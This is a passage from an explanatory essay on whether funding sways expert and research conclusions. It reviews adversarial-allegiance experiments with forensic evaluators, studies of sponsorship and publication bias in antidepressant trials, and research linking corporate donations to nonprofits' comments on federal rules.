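Here $\bar{x}_P$ and $\bar{x}_D$ are the average scores from the prosecution's and the defence's experts, and $s$ is the standard deviation within each side. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.85 means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

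| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement required | More | Less |
| Size of the effect ($d$) | 0.55 to 0.85 in the three main cases | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that the prosecution's expert scores higher | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |
| Opposing pairs in which the prosecution's score was more than two standard errors higher | 29% | 18% to 20% |

The hiring side made more difference to scores on the instrument that relies more on the scorer's judgment, as the team had expected. The smaller effect on the Static-99R is less certain. The blog post says the difference was statistically significant in one case out of four, while Short describes it as not significant.

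Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that measurement error alone should put the prosecution expert's score more than six points higher in fewer than 3% of pairs, but his team found this in 29%. This comparison overstates the side's influence, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35. A three-point difference between the sides and a $d$ of 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that spread, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher in about 16% of pairs even if the sides had no influence. Adding the three-point difference raises this to about 31%, close to what the team found, so roughly half of those large gaps come from ordinary disagreement between experts.

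The three-point difference is also about half of the six-point gap in real proceedings. Murrie and colleagues thought the pull in their experiment was weak compared with most real cases, because real experts may work with a lawyer for weeks or months, interview the offender themselves and look for different information. If they are right, steering could account for more than three of the six points, and lawyers' choices for the rest.

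No group in the experiment worked for the court, so it is unclear whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's experts scored too low, or both. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of money, since both sides paid the same. The lawyer's remarks, loyalty to a team and the hope of more work could each have contributed to the gap between the two sides' scores.

### Why the experts didn't notice

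Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could see how they compared, and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. People in public institutions named private practitioners, experienced evaluators blamed inexperience, and newer evaluators suspected experienced ones.

Evaluators outside the experiment also tended to accept that other evaluators might be biased but not that they themselves might be, according to *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised Use and Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Evaluations* (2015), which surveyed 95 of them. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic experts tend to recommend willpower and introspection as remedies. Neither is likely to help people who can't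 see their own bias. These findings are good evidence for the suspicion that a sincere denial, like Enstrom's about tobacco money, is a poor guide to whether influence occurred.

The team looked for traits that made some experts more susceptible and found none. Murrie said that not every expert showed bias, and *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a summary of the team's later review, presents the finding that only some were swayed as hopeful. But each expert worked for only one side, so nobody knows what scores the same expert would have given for the other. The two groups' scores would overlap about as much if every expert had shifted by three points from very different starting positions. The experiment measures the average effect well, but it can't identify which experts were biased.

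### Do experts choose their side?

Selection may still occur in practice, even though the experiment found steering. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) tested whether experts' prior attitudes predict whom they will work for. Neal mailed a survey to 962 forensic psychologists and analysed the answers of 206 who practised where the death penalty existed. They completed a 15-item scale of support for the death penalty, scored from 1 to 9, and said whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court.

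| Would work for | Number | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 140 (68%) | 3.33 |
| None of them | 42 (20%) | 2.69 |
| The defence, or the defence and the court | 18 (9%) | 2.04 |
| The court only | 6 (about 3%) | 3.24 |
| The prosecution, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | |

Attitudes did predict which sides psychologists would work for. Each additional point of support more than tripled the odds that a psychologist would work for anyone, rather than only for the defence or only for the defence and the court. But few respondents set such limits, so the two sides would be hiring from largely the same people. The 158 who would work for the defence and the 140 who would work for the prosecution had similar average scores on the nine-point scale, at 3.18 and 3.33.

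The 42 experts who refused all capital work opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who accepted some, so their absence makes the remaining experts on both sides slightly more favourable to the penalty. Comparing the two sides would not show this effect, much as the agreement gap can fail to show a bias that has spread through a whole field.

Neal's survey probably understates selection, because it covers which cases experts would accept but not which experts lawyers would pick. A lawyer who knows the experts' records can choose the most favourable of the 140. However, respondents stated their attitudes and their willingness to take cases in the same questionnaire, and Neal didn't check which cases they took or how they judged them. Neal expects selection and influence to compound, with lawyers influencing experts who already leaned their way.

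*Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that their preferred ways of reporting Static-99R scores varied with the side they usually worked for. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were far more likely to favour comparison with high-risk groups, which makes an offender look more dangerous. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether they picked up the practice from prosecutors or prosecutors hired them for it.

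### Later experiments

Later experiments have given mixed results. In a 2016 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts on children's testimony to review a police interview with a child who had allegedly been sexually abused, for either the prosecution or the defence. When the interview was reasonably sound, the experts planned to emphasise points that helped their side. This bias disappeared when the police had asked highly suggestive questions. The experts' side did not significantly affect how they rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview in either case, so it affected what they planned to say more than what they believed about the evidence.

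Two European teams used letters from a fictitious defence lawyer or prosecutor. Sauerland and colleagues found an allegiance effect in 2020, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not reproduce it with the same materials in 2023. Short's own experiment, in which 82 participants judged a police interrogation, also found an allegiance effect. In a second experiment with 38 people, reminding participants of an expert's duty to the court made no detectable difference, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest improvement.

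*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) included a neutral comparison group, which Murrie's experiment lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to work for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and gave them all the same ambiguous abuse case. On a scale from 0 to 100, those working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 on average, compared with 27 for those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. This suggests that only working for the defence changed participants' ratings, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance ($p = .060$).

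Otzipka and Volbert also scored which evidence participants considered most important, and this time the difference between those assigned to the defence and those assigned to the victim's lawyer was significant. They suggest that this may be a more implicit measure of bias than the ratings. But the evidence for this effect was barely stronger than for the effect on ratings ($p = .047$), and the two effects were almost the same size, so the results don't show that the side influenced participants' attention but not their conclusions. A structured method for comparing rival hypotheses didn't reduce the bias.

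Participants in the German study worked online for about half an hour and received vouchers worth a few euros. They never met a lawyer, and German courts usually appoint experts themselves. The weaker results may mean allegiance depends on personal contact and real incentives, or that Murrie and colleagues happened to find an unusually large effect.

### From a lawsuit to a grant

Grants probably sway researchers less than being hired by one side sways courtroom experts. A lawyer who hires an expert openly wants to win, and the experts in Murrie's experiment knew which kind of result would help their side before they opened a file. Many funders never state a preferred result, so a researcher may not know what they want to hear. Researchers also publish for colleagues who can challenge their methods, although real courtroom experts face cross-examination too.

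Other differences suggest that allegiance could have a stronger effect in research. The experiment involved one day's work, a short talk and $400, and nobody's career depended on it. A grant can pay for a laboratory and its staff for years, and the researcher may need the same funder again. Researchers also have far more discretion. The experts scored files that someone else had assembled, using instruments that someone else had designed, whereas a scientist can choose the question, the comparison and the outcome to measure. The contrast between the two instruments suggests that allegiance influences scores when experts have to use their judgement, and research requires a lot of judgement.

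Among reviewers of the passive-smoking research, 13% of those without industry ties concluded that passive smoking is harmless, compared with 94% of those with ties. If reviewers' leanings follow a bell curve and those beyond a certain point reach that conclusion, a shift as large as the biggest effect in Murrie's experiment, 0.85 standard deviations, would raise the 13% to about 40%. That would explain roughly a third of the 80-point gap and leave the rest to selection and filtering. Years of industry consulting could have moved people much further than a 15-minute meeting, but only an experiment that assigned funding at random could measure by how much.

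## Do the same drugs look better when their maker pays for the trial?

Murrie's team assigned experts to lawyers at random, but nobody assigns drug trials to sponsors that way. Medicine does have thousands of trials, though, and researchers have often compared the ones companies paid for with the rest. Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues reviewed 75 papers that made such comparisons in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than others to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independently funded studies reported favourable results, a 27% increase would mean that about 64% of company studies did. That would be an agreement gap of about 14 points, compared with 80 in the passive-smoking reviews.

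The usual quality checks don't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did no worse on randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The Cochrane team wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, but the journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), says only that sponsored studies "have" them. The second wording is safer because the companies may have tested better drugs.

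In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) examined investigators' personal financial ties instead of funding for the research. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and checked whether the first or last author had a tie to the drug's manufacturer, such as consulting fees, shares or a job. They found ties in 76% of the 136 positive trials and 49% of the 59 negative ones, which means that 78% of trials with a tie were positive, compared with 52% of those without. After adjustment for who funded the trial, the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high for trials with a tie (confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7).

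This adjustment can't show whether selection, steering or filtering explains the better results. The team looked for payments in the two years before publication, so a company could have hired some investigators after seeing their results. *The ties that bind*, a BMJ editorial on the study, points out that investigators with ties often run industry-funded trials, which makes the influence of ties hard to separate from that of funding. Ahn and colleagues found ties in 84% of industry-funded trials and 31% of the others. In trials without industry funding, the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether ties made any difference.

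### Same drugs, different sponsors

Comparing trials of the same drugs removes one of these problems. The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then paid for trials comparing it with Prozac, which Eli Lilly made. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials randomly assigned patients to the same two drugs and measured the same standard outcomes.

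With only three trials, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to Wyeth about one time in eight. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, made the same kind of comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Oostrom, an economist, counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author, supplied the data through its website, or appeared in the authors' conflict-of-interest statements.

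The standard outcome in antidepressant trials is the share of patients whose depression score falls by at least half. The table shows how many percentage points a drug was ahead of its comparator on this measure.

| Comparison | Lead when the drug's maker sponsored the trial | Lead in other trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All antidepressants against placebo | 17.2 (51 trials) | 7.7 (8 trials) | 9.5 |
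| Paroxetine against placebo | 16.0 (29 trials) | 2.4 (1 trial) | 13.7 |
| All antidepressants against another antidepressant | 4.9 (50 trials) | −1.6 (60 trials) | 6.6 |

(Some differences are off by a tenth because of rounding.) Oostrom could make 42 such comparisons, including those for the antipsychotics. In 31 of them, the drug did better when its maker sponsored the trial. But 37 of the 42 have only one trial on at least one side, so the individual comparisons are unreliable.

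To pool them, Oostrom used fixed effects, a method that compares each drug only with itself. The main equation is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij} + \gamma X_{ij} + G_{d(i),p(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how much better treatment $i$ did in trial $j$ than the placebo or, if there was no placebo, the least effective treatment. $\text{Sponsor}_{ij}$ is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 otherwise, and $X_{ij}$ contains the rating scale and the period of publication. The fixed effect $G$ is a separate constant for each drug in each pair of drugs. If Effexor is better than Prozac, this raises $G$ in every trial of the two, whoever paid, and can't affect $\beta$. Only pairs whose sponsorship varies between trials help estimate $\beta$, which leaves 348 of the 509 trials.

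Oostrom estimated that $\beta$ was 0.17 standard deviations (standard error 0.05). The average advantage over the placebo or weakest treatment was 0.35, so the estimated effect of sponsorship was about half as large. These are standard deviations across groups in trials, not across patients. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, on a base of 24%, and 28 percentage points more likely to be the best treatment in its trial, on a base of 39%.

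The effect was 0.16 when Oostrom compared industry trials with trials that no company sponsored, and 0.25 when industry funded both sides of the comparison. The larger effect makes sense if each company favours its own drug, because the trials on the two sides then err in opposite directions.

The result is weaker in some analyses. Weighting trials by their number of patients lowers the estimated effect to 0.10, as does dropping trials from before 1991. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate is 0.09, which is not statistically different from zero. Sponsored trials also tend to come earlier in a drug's life, and a drug approved because of a few lucky results will look worse in later trials, whoever pays for them. Controlling for the time since approval lowers the estimate to 0.14, so early luck probably explains only a small part of the effect.

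### Better drugs and weaker competitors

Without the fixed effects, sponsored treatments look 0.38 standard deviations better than unsponsored ones. Comparing each drug only with itself cuts this gap to 0.18. Some of the drop reflects companies' choice of projects, since Oostrom found that the drugs they test are more effective than those tested by governments and academics. But the drop overstates the effect of these choices, because placebos also count as unsponsored treatments and do worse than drugs.

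Companies also choose weaker drugs to compare theirs against. For a given drug, sponsored trials used comparators that were 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those in other trials, judging by the comparators' results elsewhere. This difference disappears when Oostrom compares only trials of the same pair of drugs.

Testing better drugs could be a case of shared evidence, but choosing a weak competitor is harder to excuse. Even if the result is accurate, it won't help a doctor who wants to know which drug is best. A company can do both without picking friendly researchers or changing anyone's conclusions. But if an academic would have chosen a stronger competitor without the company's money, the company has steered them towards a different question. Oostrom's 0.17 leaves out any steering of this kind, because the fixed effects hold the competitor constant.

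### How sponsors run their trials

A company can also favour its drug by how it designs a trial. Oostrom gives the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy. An unsponsored review in 1996 found that it worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then conducted a trial that found no effect on major depression. Critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's advocates didn't expect it to help such patients.

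Oostrom found little sign of this in the data on psychiatric drugs. Among trials comparing the same pair of drugs, sponsored ones took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients. Differences in the number of patients, trial length, dose, initial severity of illness, dropout rate and share of women were not statistically significant. Controlling for all the trial and patient characteristics reduced the sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. Oostrom also used these characteristics to predict how well each drug would do, and sponsored drugs had a predicted advantage of 0.006, or 4% of the sponsorship effect.

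But the 4% is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so trial design could account for almost half of the effect. The dose is missing for 23% of treatment groups and the share of women for 45%, and Oostrom filled these gaps with averages. The data also don't cover how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug. A sponsor could have gained an advantage through any of these.

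### The missing trials

Selective publication explains more of the difference. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials that regulators or companies had made available. An extra standard deviation of efficacy raised the chance of publication by 15 percentage points for sponsored drugs, but by only 3 points for unsponsored drugs, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Adding the 77 trials to the published ones reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. This is the part of the estimate that rests on observed results. Many more trials are probably missing, so Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in the sample. This suggests that researchers conducted about four trials for each one in the data. Oostrom then made two guesses about the rest:

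- If each known unpublished trial stands for four, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%.
- If the sample as a whole should be four times as large, and all the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%.

Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect. But the estimate that it explains 90% requires counting each unpublished trial 19 times, so copies of 77 trials make up about three-quarters of the data. In those 77 trials, sponsored drugs generally did worse than the same drugs without sponsorship, so adding enough copies is bound to shrink the effect. If sponsored drugs did less badly in the trials that were never found, publication bias would explain less. Oostrom calls the 90% estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and reports large standard errors.

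The FDA's files show filtering more directly, because a company seeking approval has to report all of its later-stage trials to the agency. Erick Turner's team used these files for the 2008 study of older antidepressants. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the FDA data gave smaller effects than the journals for all 12 drugs, from 10% smaller for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 41% smaller for nefazodone.

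In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 negative ones. Companies differed a lot in whether they made negative trials public. None of the five negative trials of vilazodone appeared in journals, though both positive ones did, while all four negative trials of vortioxetine were available to readers.

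This evidence makes it more plausible that filtering, rather than selection of people or steering, explains much of Oostrom's result. Oostrom's data don't show whether companies, investigators or journals kept the missing trials from being published. But journals' general bias against negative results can't be the whole explanation, because it should affect unsponsored trials too.

Oostrom's measure uses the same standard outcome for every trial, so it also misses bias in papers that report a disappointing number and then describe the drug as a success. The mismatch that the Cochrane review found between results and conclusions suggests that this happens more often in sponsored studies, which could be a form of steering.

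### After journals required registration

If companies hide trials, requiring them to register each trial in advance should reduce the sponsorship effect. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials unless investigators had registered them publicly before enrolling patients. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 among trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 among later ones, a statistically significant drop. The effect was roughly zero among registered trials, though the difference from unregistered trials was significant only at the 10% level.

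Turner and colleagues found a similar improvement. The share of negative trials reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. Journals inflated the older drugs' effect by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the newer ones. These standard deviations are measured across patients, unlike Oostrom's.

Registration may not be the only reason for the improvement. A US law passed in 2007 required companies to report results for many trials, although Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half complied. Attitudes to transparency were also changing. Only 12% of the treatment groups in Oostrom's published sample came from registered trials, and those trials took place about ten years later than unregistered trials of the same drugs.

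This finding also seems to conflict with the estimate of how many trials are missing. Oostrom's figure of three missing trials for each one in the sample comes from trials registered between 2006 and 2010, when the sponsorship effect was already small. If missing trials cause the effect, we would expect it to be large when so many were missing. Perhaps companies hid even more trials before 2005, or perhaps the later ones went missing for reasons that had less to do with their results. Registration lets people notice when a trial is missing, which helps against filtering, but it doesn't force anybody to publish the results.

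### What other tests have found

Kush Dhody, the president of a contract research company, was quoted in Drug Discovery News warning that Oostrom's results for psychiatric drugs may not apply to other drugs, and that the study doesn't fully capture unpublished trials. Both criticisms are fair, and Oostrom acknowledges the uncertainty about each. Results may differ for other drugs because psychiatric outcomes depend on an observer's ratings, which leave more room for bias than laboratory tests do.

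Studies that cover more of medicine tend to find smaller effects. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies that had compared similar trials within the same meta-analyses, covering 2,725 trials. Measured by odds ratios, commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by about 5% on average, which could easily be chance. Studies that looked only at whether a company had paid found no exaggeration. Studies that assessed the risk that the funder had influenced the trial found that high-risk trials exaggerated benefits by 12%. This suggests that a company's control over a trial matters more than its money, but the team says the result needs confirmation.

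A larger project by some of the same researchers covers 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a conference abstract by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, estimates that commercially funded trials exaggerate intervention effects by 10% (confidence interval 4% to 16%). This estimate is preliminary and uses only about a fifth of the project's data.

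Some studies of individual conditions showed no clear advantage from sponsorship. Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024), in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, found that sponsors' drugs had no advantage over competitors on overall symptoms in blinded schizophrenia trials (a difference of 0.00), though they did better on some other outcomes. They tested whether the sponsor's drug wins, while Oostrom tested whether the same drug does better with sponsorship, but their finding fits with Oostrom's weak result for antipsychotics. In *Influence of study characteristics, methodological rigour and publication bias on efficacy*, a meta-analysis of drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, fully sponsored trials had smaller effects than the rest, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

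### The same drugs but different investigators

Oostrom's fixed effects hold the drugs constant but not the investigators. Other investigators ran the trials of Effexor and Prozac that Wyeth didn't fund, so we can't tell from those trials what Wyeth's investigators would have found without its money.

Suppose some psychiatrists prefer to recruit the kind of patient who responds well to Effexor, and Wyeth hires them because of their earlier results. Effexor will do better in Wyeth's trials even though nobody has changed how they work, just as Morganroth's methods favoured the antiarrhythmic drugs before any company funded his work. If Wyeth instead hires psychiatrists at random and they start recruiting such patients to please the company, Effexor gets the same advantage. Oostrom's $\beta$ would be the same in both cases. Controlling for age, sex and severity would help only if those variables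 captured whatever makes these patients respond well.

Blinding removes one way a funder could change what researchers conclude. The experts in Murrie's experiment knew which side they were on when they scored an offender, but psychiatrists in a double-blind trial aren't supposed to know which patients are taking the sponsor's drug. The sponsor's influence would have to come mainly through the choice of patients, the conduct of the trial, the analysis or the write-up.

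In many of these trials, the investigators weren't independent of the sponsor. Companies run some trials themselves, and Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if one of the authors worked for its maker. An employee following the company's plan isn't much like an academic who receives a grant, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research grants.

The same method could be applied wherever funded and independent teams test the same product, including AI models, but it still couldn't show whether the money had influenced anyone. To show that, researchers would need to compare trials of the same drugs by the same investigator, some funded by the maker and some not. Oostrom's data contain too few trials for this, since most comparisons have only one trial on one side.

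## Do recipients move towards a donor after the money arrives?

Oostrom could compare results for the same drug under different funding, but not for the same investigator. Records of corporate donations make such a comparison possible for nonprofits, because the same nonprofit often gets a company's money in some years and not in others. A nonprofit that has always agreed with the company should side with it as often before a gift as after. If it sides with the company more often after the gift, long-standing agreement can't explain the change.

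In symbols, suppose that recipient $g$ favours the donor in year $t$ by

$$y_{gt} = a_g + u_{gt} + \beta D_{gt}.$$

Here $a_g$ is the recipient's permanent leaning, $u_{gt}$ is whatever makes it friendlier or less friendly in that particular year, and $D_{gt}$ is 1 after the gift and 0 before it. Subtracting the year before from the year after leaves

$$\beta + (u_{\text{after}} - u_{\text{before}}).$$

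Comparing each recipient before and after the money arrives cancels out any permanent leaning, so it rules out the ordinary kind of selection, in which a donor funds people who have always agreed with it. It doesn't cancel out a temporary leaning, so if a donor gives just when a recipient is already moving towards its views, that movement will look like an effect of the money.

### Comments on federal rules

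The largest study of this kind is *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021). Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone, and consider them. Companies comment, and so do charities, research groups and campaigners, whom officials may see as more neutral. The economists collected 981,232 comments that organisations had posted on a government website between 2003 and 2016. They matched these with tax filings in which the foundations of large US companies list their grants. This gave them 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

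For every possible pair of a company $f$ and a nonprofit $g$, they recorded whether both commented on the same rule in year $t$ ($CC_{fgt}$), and whether the company's foundation gave to the nonprofit in that year or the year before ($D_{fg,t-1}$). They then estimated

$$CC_{fgt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_{fg,t-1} + \delta_{fg} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{fgt}.$$

The fixed effect $\delta_{fg}$ works like Oostrom's, so a drug company's habit of funding health charities and commenting on the same rules as they do can't affect $\beta_1$. The other, $\delta_t$, accounts for years when everyone comments more.

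| What the comparison holds constant | Rise in the chance of a joint comment after a recent gift |
|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 percentage points |
| The year, the company and the nonprofit | 0.727 |
| The year and the pair | 0.133 |
| The pair, plus how active the company and the nonprofit each were in that year | 0.080 |

Joint comments occur in only 0.175% of all combinations of pair and year. The rise of 0.133 points is 76% of that figure, and the rise of 0.080 points in the strictest comparison is 46% of it. The 0.175% is an average for all possible pairs, nearly all of which never exchange money. Fisman, in a summary also called *Hall of Mirrors*, nevertheless presents the 76% as an increase over other years for the same company and nonprofit. Pairs with a recent gift comment jointly about 1.3% of the time, judging by the first row of the table. For them, the gift raises the chance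 from roughly 1.2% to 1.3%, an increase of about 11%.

The drop from 1.167 to 0.133 means lasting differences between pairs account for almost nine-tenths of the raw association. Most of this is probably selection or shared interests. But if a company funds a nonprofit every year and influences it throughout, there is no unfunded year to compare, and the fixed effect absorbs the influence too.

The timing is consistent with the money having an effect. Gifts from the previous year strongly predict joint comments, while gifts from the same year, some of which arrive after the comment, predict them only weakly. In the strictest comparison, gifts from the following year don't predict them. If nonprofits were commenting in the hope of a later gift, as an AI evaluator with a pending grant application might, gifts from the following year would predict joint comments too.

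### Did the nonprofits say what their donors said?

The second finding concerns the content of the comments. Bertrand and colleagues turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its words, with more weight on words that few other comments contained. They then used latent semantic analysis, a technique that treats words as related if they tend to occur in the same documents. The similarity between a company's comment $v_f$ and a nonprofit's comment $v_g$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

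$$S_{fg} = \frac{v_f \cdot v_g}{\lVert v_f \rVert \, \lVert v_g \rVert}.$$

Two comments with the same mix of words score 1, and two with nothing in common score about 0.

After a recent gift, a nonprofit's comment was 0.061 standard deviations more similar to the donor's than in the same pair's other joint comments. This difference is small: if the scores follow a bell curve, a joint comment after a gift would be more similar than one without a gift about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if gifts had no effect. The estimate is also uncertain (standard error 0.035) and statistically significant only at the 10% level. Comparing only comments to the same agency from the same industry and type of nonprofit reduced it to 0.032.

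Nonprofits could have been using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, so Bertrand and colleagues measured how negative each comment was. Gifts made no detectable difference to how closely a nonprofit's tone matched its donor's. They conclude that this kind of opposition is unlikely to explain their results. But there was also no sign in this test that nonprofits moved towards their donors' positions. Counting negative words is a crude way to measure a position, so the test may have missed a real change. The evidence that gifts affect which rules nonprofits comment on is much stronger than the evidence that gifts affect what they say.

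The third finding concerns the discussion of comments that agencies publish with a final rule. This discussion was 0.16 standard deviations closer to a company's comment if one of the company's recent grantees had commented too. Among agencies that usually name commenters, the company also received about 33% more citations. Controlling for what the company spent on lobbying the agency didn't change these results. However, a company that recruits allies for a rule may also write a better comment on it. The team also compared the company's comment with the agency's discussion rather than with the rule itself, so the result is clearer evidence of attention from the agency than of influence over policy.

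### Comments for sale, or well-timed gifts?

Bertrand and colleagues offer two readings of these patterns. In the "comments-for-sale" reading, nonprofits change what they say in return for money, which is steering. In the "comments facilitation" reading, a company looks for nonprofits that already agree with it about a new rule and gives them the means to say so. This is selection, but the company times its donations to suit the rule.

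One of the researchers' examples could reflect either the donor's influence or prior agreement. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes affordable housing and credit for poorer families. The next year, both objected in comments on a proposed mortgage rule that large down payments would keep people from buying homes. The bank had a commercial interest in weakening the rule, but Greenlining might have objected for the sake of the families it serves even without the grant. The researchers say they aren't alleging any deception.

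The timing counts in favour of steering, because selection would require a company to find nonprofits that agreed with it on this particular rule more than they usually did, and to pay them within about a year of the comment. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies could do this so reliably. They also describe cases in which the bargain was fairly open. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from an electricity company and sent the state regulator comments copied from the company's lobbying material. The branch's director later said that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the utilities. An example of renewal pressure comes from St. Louis, where a coal company stopped funding another NAACP branch after the branch criticised fossil fuels to a federal agency.

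But that precision may not be hard to achieve. Large companies employ specialists who follow the agencies daily, so they often know about a rule early enough to look for allies. The gifts went more often to nonprofits with expertise in the agency concerned, as one would expect if companies were choosing suitable allies. In the 2018 working paper version of *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues also found that gifts and joint comments were most closely linked in areas where the nonprofit commented most often anyway. They took this as evidence that companies weren't mainly paying opponents to keep quiet. It also fits with companies paying for comments from organisations that already had views to express.

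These cases can't show how common steering is, because they became public through lawsuits, leaks and journalists looking for misconduct, which leaves out grants that changed nothing. The results for nonprofits also may not apply directly to researchers. Research-oriented nonprofits commented more than others, but gifts seemed to make less difference to whether they commented. That last result was marginally significant at best.

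### Why regulators can be misled either way

Suppose ten nonprofits have a view on a proposed rule. Five agree with a company and five disagree, but each can afford to comment on only one rule in five. On average, the regulator will hear from one nonprofit on each side.

If the company pays all five of its supporters to comment, the regulator hears from five nonprofits in favour and one against. No nonprofit has changed its mind, and every comment is sincere. The company could get the same result by paying the four opponents, who would otherwise have stayed silent, to comment in its favour. A regulator who doesn't know about the payments will see the same five-to-one majority in both cases and overestimate the company's support.

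Fisman therefore argues for telling regulators about financial ties between commenters, whichever reading is correct. With disclosure, the regulator would know not to count the five comments as independent support, but not whether the five commenters believed what they wrote. Similarly, in Holman and Bruner's simulation, grants misled the community by increasing the output of researchers whose methods never changed.

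### Coca-Cola and the children's dentists

One of the best-known examples of a recipient changing its position after a donation is the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry (AAPD), the US association of children's dentists. In 2003 its foundation accepted $1 million from Coca-Cola's foundation. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the AAPD called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay before the donation and described the evidence as "unclear" afterwards.

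The association's own documents make it less clear that the money led to the second phrase than the two phrases alone suggest. In a statement responding to critics, the AAPD quoted its president, David Curtis, as saying that the evidence was "certainly not clear on the exact role" of soft drinks in children's oral disease. It added that its foundation's board, made up mainly of children's dentists, had always chosen the research topics and educational messages. Yet the AAPD kept the old wording in at least one official document after the gift, a 2005 revision of its policy on vending machines, which said that frequent consumption of sugars in any drink "can be a significant factor" in tooth decay. Curtis's remark is compatible with that wording, since one can believe that sugary drinks cause decay and still be unsure how much of it they cause.

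The account of the change also comes from an opponent of the gift. Bertrand and colleagues take it from a 2005 article by Michael Jacobson, who ran the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health-advocacy group. CSPI (2003) had written to the association while it was still negotiating with Coca-Cola. In CSPI's *Pediatric dentists accused of selling out to coke*, Jacobson predicted that critics would accurately accuse the dentists of having "made a deal with the devil". His opposition gave him a reason to choose the two most contrasting statements, though it doesn't make his account wrong.

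If the association did soften its position, it could have done so for several reasons. Curtis may have played down the evidence because the association now had a deal to defend, which would be steering. Or Curtis may have doubted the evidence for years, and an association with such a president may have been more willing to take Coca-Cola's money. The association's views could also have already been shifting when the company approached it. The 2018 working paper concedes this last possibility "even" for the Coca-Cola case. Statements from the years before the negotiations, and from similar health associations that received no money, would help distinguish between these explanations.

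A church in Cleveland is a more convincing example because its opposition came just before the gift. Its leader had expressed concerns about an electricity company's plan, and members of the congregation had marched against it. The company's foundation gave the church $100,000 in 2016, and that year the leader was the first to sign a letter from local clergy supporting the plan. But the company could have persuaded the leader by argument rather than with the gift.

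### An economics course for judges

Funders can also change people's views by paying for persuasion rather than paying the people themselves. From 1976 to 1998, almost half of US federal judges attended the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week economics course. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. The judges, who have life tenure, got a free stay at a beachside hotel but were not paid to decide cases in any particular way.

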